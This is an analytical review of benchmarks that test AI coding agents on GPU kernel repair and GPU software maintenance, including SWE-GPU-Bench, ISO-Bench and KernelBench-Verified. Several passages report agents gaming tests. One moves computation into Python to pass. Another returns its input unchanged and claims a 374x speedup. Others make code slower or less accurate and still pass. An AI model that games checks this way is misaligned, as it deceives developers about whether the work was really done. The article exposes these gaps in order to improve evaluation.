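Four of the seven models had written some of the faulty programs themselves. To compensate, Li and colleagues gave a model four attempts at its own bugs instead of five. This corrects for the extra attempt, but not for the possibility that a model misunderstood an instruction when writing the program and will misunderstand it again when repairing it.

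The test included no Claude or Gemini models, and no scores seem to exist for models released since May 2026. Scores on other coding benchmarks have risen fast, so the results for GPT-5.4 are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

### Near-miss kernels: repair or start again?

When a model writes a kernel that doesn't work, people usually discard it and have the model write another. CUDABeaver doesn't test this option, because even its repeated setting starts from the faulty program. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) compared regenerating a kernel with debugging it.

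Sun and colleagues used 27 kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, which are neural-network processors rather than GPUs. Models have much less knowledge of programming these chips than of CUDA. CANNBot, Huawei's own set of coding agents, had written the kernels, and all 27 were near misses, meaning that they compiled and ran but gave wrong numbers. The researchers built a repair agent and ran it once on each kernel. For comparison, they had CANNBot rewrite each kernel from scratch three times, using the same language model.

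| Approach | Kernels that passed |
|---|---|
| One repair run | 18 of 27 (66.7%) |
| One new version, average of three trials | 25.9% |
| Best of three new versions | 11 of 27 (40.7%) |

Repair did significantly better than each single rewriting trial, but its lead over the best of three could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Eleven kernels passed only after repair and four only after rewriting, so trying both can help.

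Repair used 92.8% fewer tokens per success than three rewrites. Most of those tokens were text the model had already processed and could read from a cache. Excluding them, repair used 88% fewer.

CANNBot had already failed once on every kernel chosen, which favoured repair. The result therefore doesn't show that repair would beat rewriting on an average task, but this doesn't matter to a developer deciding whether to repair or rewrite a nearly working kernel.

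The repair agent also had help that an ordinary model lacks, including a store of known faults and fixes for Ascend chips. Without that store, it repaired 13 kernels instead of 18. CANNBot's own repair mode repaired 12 of the same faulty kernels. Neither difference is statistically significant with so few kernels.

One of the stored facts concerns rounding. In an example from outside the 27, a kernel computed running totals with 32-bit numbers, while Huawei's reference program rounded each step to 16 bits. Although 32-bit arithmetic is normally more accurate, the kernel failed because its results differed too much from the reference. The repair added the same rounding. Numerical code may therefore be marked wrong only because it doesn't match the reference closely enough.

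Sun and colleagues checked the repairs more strictly than many benchmarks do. The agent used a quick set of tests to guide its repairs, and a larger set determined whether the kernel passed. Of the 18 repairs that appeared to succeed on the quick set, 3 failed the larger set and 3 had no valid result on it. The researchers also checked that the chip's own kernel did the calculation, because an agent can pass the tests by moving the calculation into the surrounding Python code. One repair got every number right but broke this rule, so they counted it as a failure.

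That check catches one way of avoiding the hard part of the task, but not repair by degeneration in general. Sun and colleagues mention slower fallback code as a danger but set no minimum speed, so a kernel that a repair made ten times slower would still count among the 18.

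## SWE-GPU-Bench: maintaining real GPU software

Programmers who maintain GPU software often have to change several files in a large project at once. *SWE-GPU-Bench*, published in November 2026, tests this kind of work with 417 tasks from real projects. Like SWE-bench, it takes merged pull requests, hides their tests and runs those tests on the model's patch.

### Why SWE-bench's method needs changes

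SWE-bench's projects are mostly Python packages, and their tests run on an ordinary computer. A GPU project typically combines CUDA kernels, C++ code that starts the kernels, Python functions that users call to run them, and build files, for a tool such as CMake, that specify how to compile everything. Adding one option to a kernel can require changes to all four, and the project may not compile if the changes don't match.

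A test may also need a particular chip, a matching version of the CUDA toolkit and the right compiler settings, because some code for NVIDIA's H100 chip uses instructions that the older A100 lacks. Many pull requests don't explain how to run their tests, or they rely on the project's own test servers. Others have no suitable tests. In *pytest-gpu-proof*, Plancher (2026) blames the high price of cloud test machines with GPUs for "severe under-testing" of GPU code in robotics.

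### From pull requests to 417 tasks

SWE-GPU-Bench draws on merged pull requests from 30 projects, including the GPU compiler Triton, the machine learning framework TensorFlow, and llama.cpp, a program for running language models. Fixed rules selected pull requests that resolved an issue and changed both a test and some GPU-related code or build files. A size limit excluded major redesigns. GPT-5.2 then judged whether the problem was clear, whether the tests exercised the change, and whether the task could run on an A100 or H100.

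Next, a coding agent on a machine with a suitable GPU worked out how to build each project and run the relevant tests. It read the project's build files, tried commands and corrected the ones that failed. The benchmark's builders then replayed its commands in a clean container without the agent. As in SWE-bench, the tests had to fail before the gold patch was applied and pass afterward.

Finally, a language model wrote each task's description based on the pull request and its gold patch. The model was told to leave out file names and details of the solution, but to name any new function or parameter that the hidden tests use. Naming these should prevent cases like the missing `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified. People checked every description for leaks and every set of test commands for relevance.

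SWE-GPU-Bench has a general set of 378 tasks and a set of 39 tasks with speed measurements, called Perf-Replay. Eighteen pull requests appear in both sets, so the tasks come from 399 in total. The median gold patch changes 80 lines in 3 files, compared with about 15 lines in SWE-bench, and more than half of the tasks involve two or more languages.

### One task: a bias for every column

CUTLASS is NVIDIA's library of building blocks for matrix multiplication. After multiplying two matrices, a neural network often adds a list of numbers called a bias to the result. One part of CUTLASS could add one bias number to each row, and pull request 1275 let it add one to each column instead:

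| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the multiplication | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| With the bias 10, 20 added by row | 11, 12, 13 | 24, 25, 26 |
| With the bias 10, 20, 30 added by column | 11, 22, 33 | 14, 25, 36 |

The programmer chooses between the two when compiling, and existing programs must still add the bias by row. The developers added 71 lines and removed 9 across four files.

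The pull request didn't say how to build or test the change. The agent found commands that, with simpler file names and most settings left out, look like this:

```
cmake -S repo -B build -DCUTLASS_NVCC_ARCHS=90a
nvcc --generate-code=arch=compute_90a,code=[sm_90a] -c bias_test.cu
c++ *.o -o bias_test
./bias_test --gtest_filter=*_PerColBias
```

The code `90a` stands for the H100's architecture. The first line prepares the build, the next two compile the test and join its parts, and the last runs only the new test case.

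The task description says that existing tests must still pass, but these commands don't run them. A patch that broke the row option could therefore count as resolving the task, as long as the code compiled. The builders wanted narrow tests, and reviewers revised or rejected commands that ran far more than the change required. SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests are better at catching patches that break existing behavior.

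According to the description, the model must also update a reference calculation on the CPU, which the tests compare with the GPU's result. Because the model writes part of the reference used to check its work, a patch with the same mistake in both the CPU and GPU code might pass.

The description doesn't say how a program should turn on the column option. The hidden test has to turn it on the developers' way, so it might not compile with a correct patch that uses a different way. OpenAI found overly strict tests of this kind in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. No outside audit of SWE-GPU-Bench seems to exist yet.

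### Results

The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI and the others in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Each agent had one attempt per task. In the oracle setting, the model wrote its changes in a single answer. The table shows resolve rates for some of the models tested in both settings.

| Model | Oracle | Agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 49.2% | 58.3% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 47.6% | 58.0% | 10.4 |
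| GPT-5.6-Sol | 38.5% | 56.7% | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.3% | 55.3% | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.4% | 43.3% | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 12.9% | 33.0% | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.1% | 26.5% | 18.4 |

The top four agents scored within three points of each other, which is too close to rank them from a single run. The last two rows cover a different selection of tasks because the builders revised the benchmark after some older models became unavailable. The only Claude and Gemini models in the results are Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are both from 2025 and were tested only in the oracle setting.

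Code from the newest models almost always compiled. The compile rate was 100% in both the agent and oracle settings for GPT-6-Astra, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For GPT-5.1-Codex, it was 57.8% in the agent setting and 31.6% in the oracle setting.

SWE-GPU-Bench attributes the difference to rapid progress, which is surely most of the explanation, but the new figures look almost too good. For each of the five newest models, every patch that could be applied also compiled, even when the model wrote it in one go without a compiler. Perhaps this measure covers only the project's own build, not the hidden tests. CUTLASS, for example, consists largely of C++ templates, which the compiler checks fully only when a program uses them. Some of the failed tests might therefore be compile errors.

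The builders break the results down by type of task for only four older models. The table shows their resolve rates as agents.

| Tasks | GPT-5.1-Codex | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 37.3% | 34.0% | 31.0% | 28.9% |
| Features | 25.6% | 25.6% | 17.2% | 23.1% |
| Speed | 16.7% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 16.7% |
| Gold patch edits 1–2 files | 37.5% | 31.6% | 29.3% | 27.8% |
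| Gold patch edits 3–4 files | 27.3% | 40.0% | 20.8% | 45.0% |
| Gold patch edits 5 or more files | 21.4% | 17.1% | 17.9% | 17.1% |

All four models did better on bug fixes than on features or speed tasks, and all four did worst when the gold patch edited five or more files. SWE-GPU-Bench suggests that a bug fix is often a small local correction, such as a missing check at the edge of an array, while a feature needs matching changes in several components. Scores didn't fall steadily as the number of files grew, though. Two models did best on tasks with three or four files, probably because these groups of tasks are small. The newest models may have different weaknesses, especially since they now fail less often at the build.

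### How much of the gain comes from feedback?

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 24.3% when it was told which files to edit and 55.3% when it worked as an agent, even though it then had to find the right files itself. An agent can build the project, run its existing tests and correct its mistakes. SWE-GPU-Bench concludes that this feedback helps more than being told which files to edit.

That is plausible, but the two settings also differ in other ways. An agent can read the whole project, including code that calls the changed functions and tests that show how to use them. In the oracle setting, the model sees only the files to edit and the project's README. The five newest models also used far more tokens as agents, an average of 3.0 million per task compared with 47,000 in the oracle setting. Most of the difference is text that an agent rereads at each step, but the agents also wrote about six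 times as much.

The two settings may not cover the same tasks. The newest agents' scores all match a whole number of successes out of 300 tasks (175 gives 58.3%, for instance), but GPT-6-Astra's oracle score of 49.2% does not. That score does match a whole number out of the 378 tasks in the general set, but an agent score of 58.0% does not.

If DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's patches really compiled every time in both settings, compiler messages can't explain its gain of 31 points. The gain would have to come from test results, from reading more of the project or from the extra work. To isolate the effect of feedback, the builders could have added a third setting in which the agent may read every file but not run anything.

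### The 39 tasks with a stopwatch

Each Perf-Replay task has a hidden benchmark command that measures one quantity, such as a kernel's running time. If the patch passes the correctness tests, the harness runs the benchmark on the old and patched code and reports the percentage improvement. Unlike CUDABeaver, SWE-GPU-Bench has no performance gate.

| | Compiled | Passed the tests | Average gain of passing patches |
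|---|---|---|---|
| Gold patch | 39 of 39 | 39 of 39 | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 15 of 39 | 3 of 39 | 3.3% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 10 of 39 | 2 of 39 | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 of 39 | 1 of 39 | 4.3% |

These results show that agents of that generation rarely wrote patches that passed the tests and could be timed. The results are therefore almost no help in judging which agent writes faster code. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest average gain of the four, but its average comes from a single patch. SWE-GPU-Bench calls the gains preliminary for this reason. It reports no Perf-Replay results for the newest models, which would probably pass many more of the tests.

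The three tasks that GPT-5.1-Codex passed are more informative one by one:

| Task | GPT-5.1-Codex's gain | Developers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| CUTLASS 53 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| TensorFlow 113198 | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| FlashInfer 588 | 2.1% | 11.4% |

Ordinary timing noise could produce gains as small as 0.1% and 0.3%, so the CUTLASS task can't show whether the agent beat the developers. On the TensorFlow task, the agent nearly matched them with a different design.

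The FlashInfer task shows how two correct patches can differ in speed. FlashInfer is a library of kernels for running language models, and the task concerns a kernel that stores data about new tokens in memory. The old kernel gave one block of threads to each user request, which left much of the GPU idle when there were few requests. GPT-5.1-Codex and the developers both split the work by token instead, but GPT-5.1-Codex's patch recalculated each token's position on every call and made the CPU wait for a number from the GPU. The developers' patch prepared the positions beforehand and used a faster method of division.

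Part of the developers' lead comes from the benchmark not timing that preparation. A program that prepares the positions once and uses them for many calls does get the saving, but one that has to prepare them for each call saves less.

Speed tasks in the general set have no benchmark command. Their tests must fail on the old code, so they presumably check something other than speed, such as a new function that came with the optimisation. A patch that passes them without making anything faster counts as resolved. Bug fixes also count as resolved if they pass their tests, so repair by degeneration goes unnoticed.

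### ISO-Bench and KernelBench

In *ISO-Bench*, Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measure speed in all 54 tasks, which come from vLLM and SGLang, two programs that serve language models to many users. A patch succeeds if it is no more than 5% slower than the developers' version and a language model judges that it addresses the right bottleneck. They also checked whether the served model still worked, and found that one fast patch had cut the model's accuracy on a test from 32% to 0%.

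When the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab released its kernel-writing benchmark KernelBench in early 2025, the best models matched the speed of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, in fewer than 20% of cases. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5, given five attempts, wrote a correct kernel for at least 96% of the problems at each level of difficulty. Its correct kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the original rules, but only 0.88 times when PyTorch used a standard speed setting and hidden tests varied the inputs. One kernel that was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero returned its input unchanged. It passed because the original test had no negative numbers, and its reported speedup was 374 times.

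### Which real faults are missing?

In *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems*, Gao, Bi and colleagues (2026) examined 300 closed GitHub issues from seven libraries, including CUTLASS, FlashInfer and Triton. The benchmark's tasks can be compared with the problems they found.

| Symptom | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does not install or load | 82 | The installer can't find PyTorch |
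| Does not compile | 73 | A compiler upgrade produces invalid code |
| Crashes | 63 | No kernel exists for a certain group size |
| Gives wrong results | 53 | Training uses inaccurate gradients |
| Runs slowly | 23 | A slightly larger input size cuts speed by 41% |
| Hangs | 6 | A multiplication never finishes for some matrix sizes |

In more than half of the issues, the problem arose before the GPU ran anything. Installation problems account for 82 of the issues, or 27%, but are almost entirely absent from SWE-GPU-Bench because the harness installs everything before the agent starts. Their share depends on which libraries are studied. The library bitsandbytes accounts for 47 of the 82, and without it the share falls to 16%.

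Many of these problems also have no patch. The most common cause, with 76 issues, was a conflict between software versions. In one case, a call to the library FlashAttention failed because the user's copy of PyTorch was built for CUDA 11.3, and installing a copy built for CUDA 11.6 fixed it. The fix didn't change FlashAttention's code, so there was no pull request to turn into a task.

SWE-GPU-Bench leaves out faults tied to one chip unless the chip is an A100 or H100. Gao and colleagues attribute 24 issues to hardware that didn't support an operation. For example, one bitsandbytes kernel couldn't run on a V100, an older NVIDIA chip that lacks the necessary circuits. On the newer B200, a FlashAttention kernel failed for some small input sizes because it needed too much of the chip's fast memory. SWE-GPU-Bench can't reproduce either failure. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs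 Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026), which covers 397 bugs, also puts device-specific bugs in a separate category.

Some bugs appear only with certain software versions. For example, a FlashInfer function that picks a language model's next token sometimes returned a token that didn't exist. The maintainer couldn't reproduce this at first, because it happened only in some CUDA installations. The function used the same variable for input and output, which one version of an NVIDIA component didn't allow. In a benchmark with one fixed container per task, the agent never has to find out which installation triggers such a bug.

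SWE-GPU-Bench can include bugs that depend on the size of the data, but it grades patches only on the sizes in its hidden tests. In the library xFormers, a kernel stored a count as a 16-bit number with a maximum of 32,767, so longer inputs produced invalid results. The developers switched to a larger number type and added tests with very long inputs. Without those tests, a patch that left the bug in place would have passed.

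Gao and colleagues themselves probably undercount the hardest faults, because they replaced any issue whose cause nobody had established. Both their study and the benchmark also leave out faults that nobody has reported. *Racer* (2026) found 76 previously unknown bugs in GPU kernels already in use, 41 of which have since been confirmed. The projects' own tests had missed these bugs, and SWE-GPU-Bench uses the same kind of tests to grade patches.
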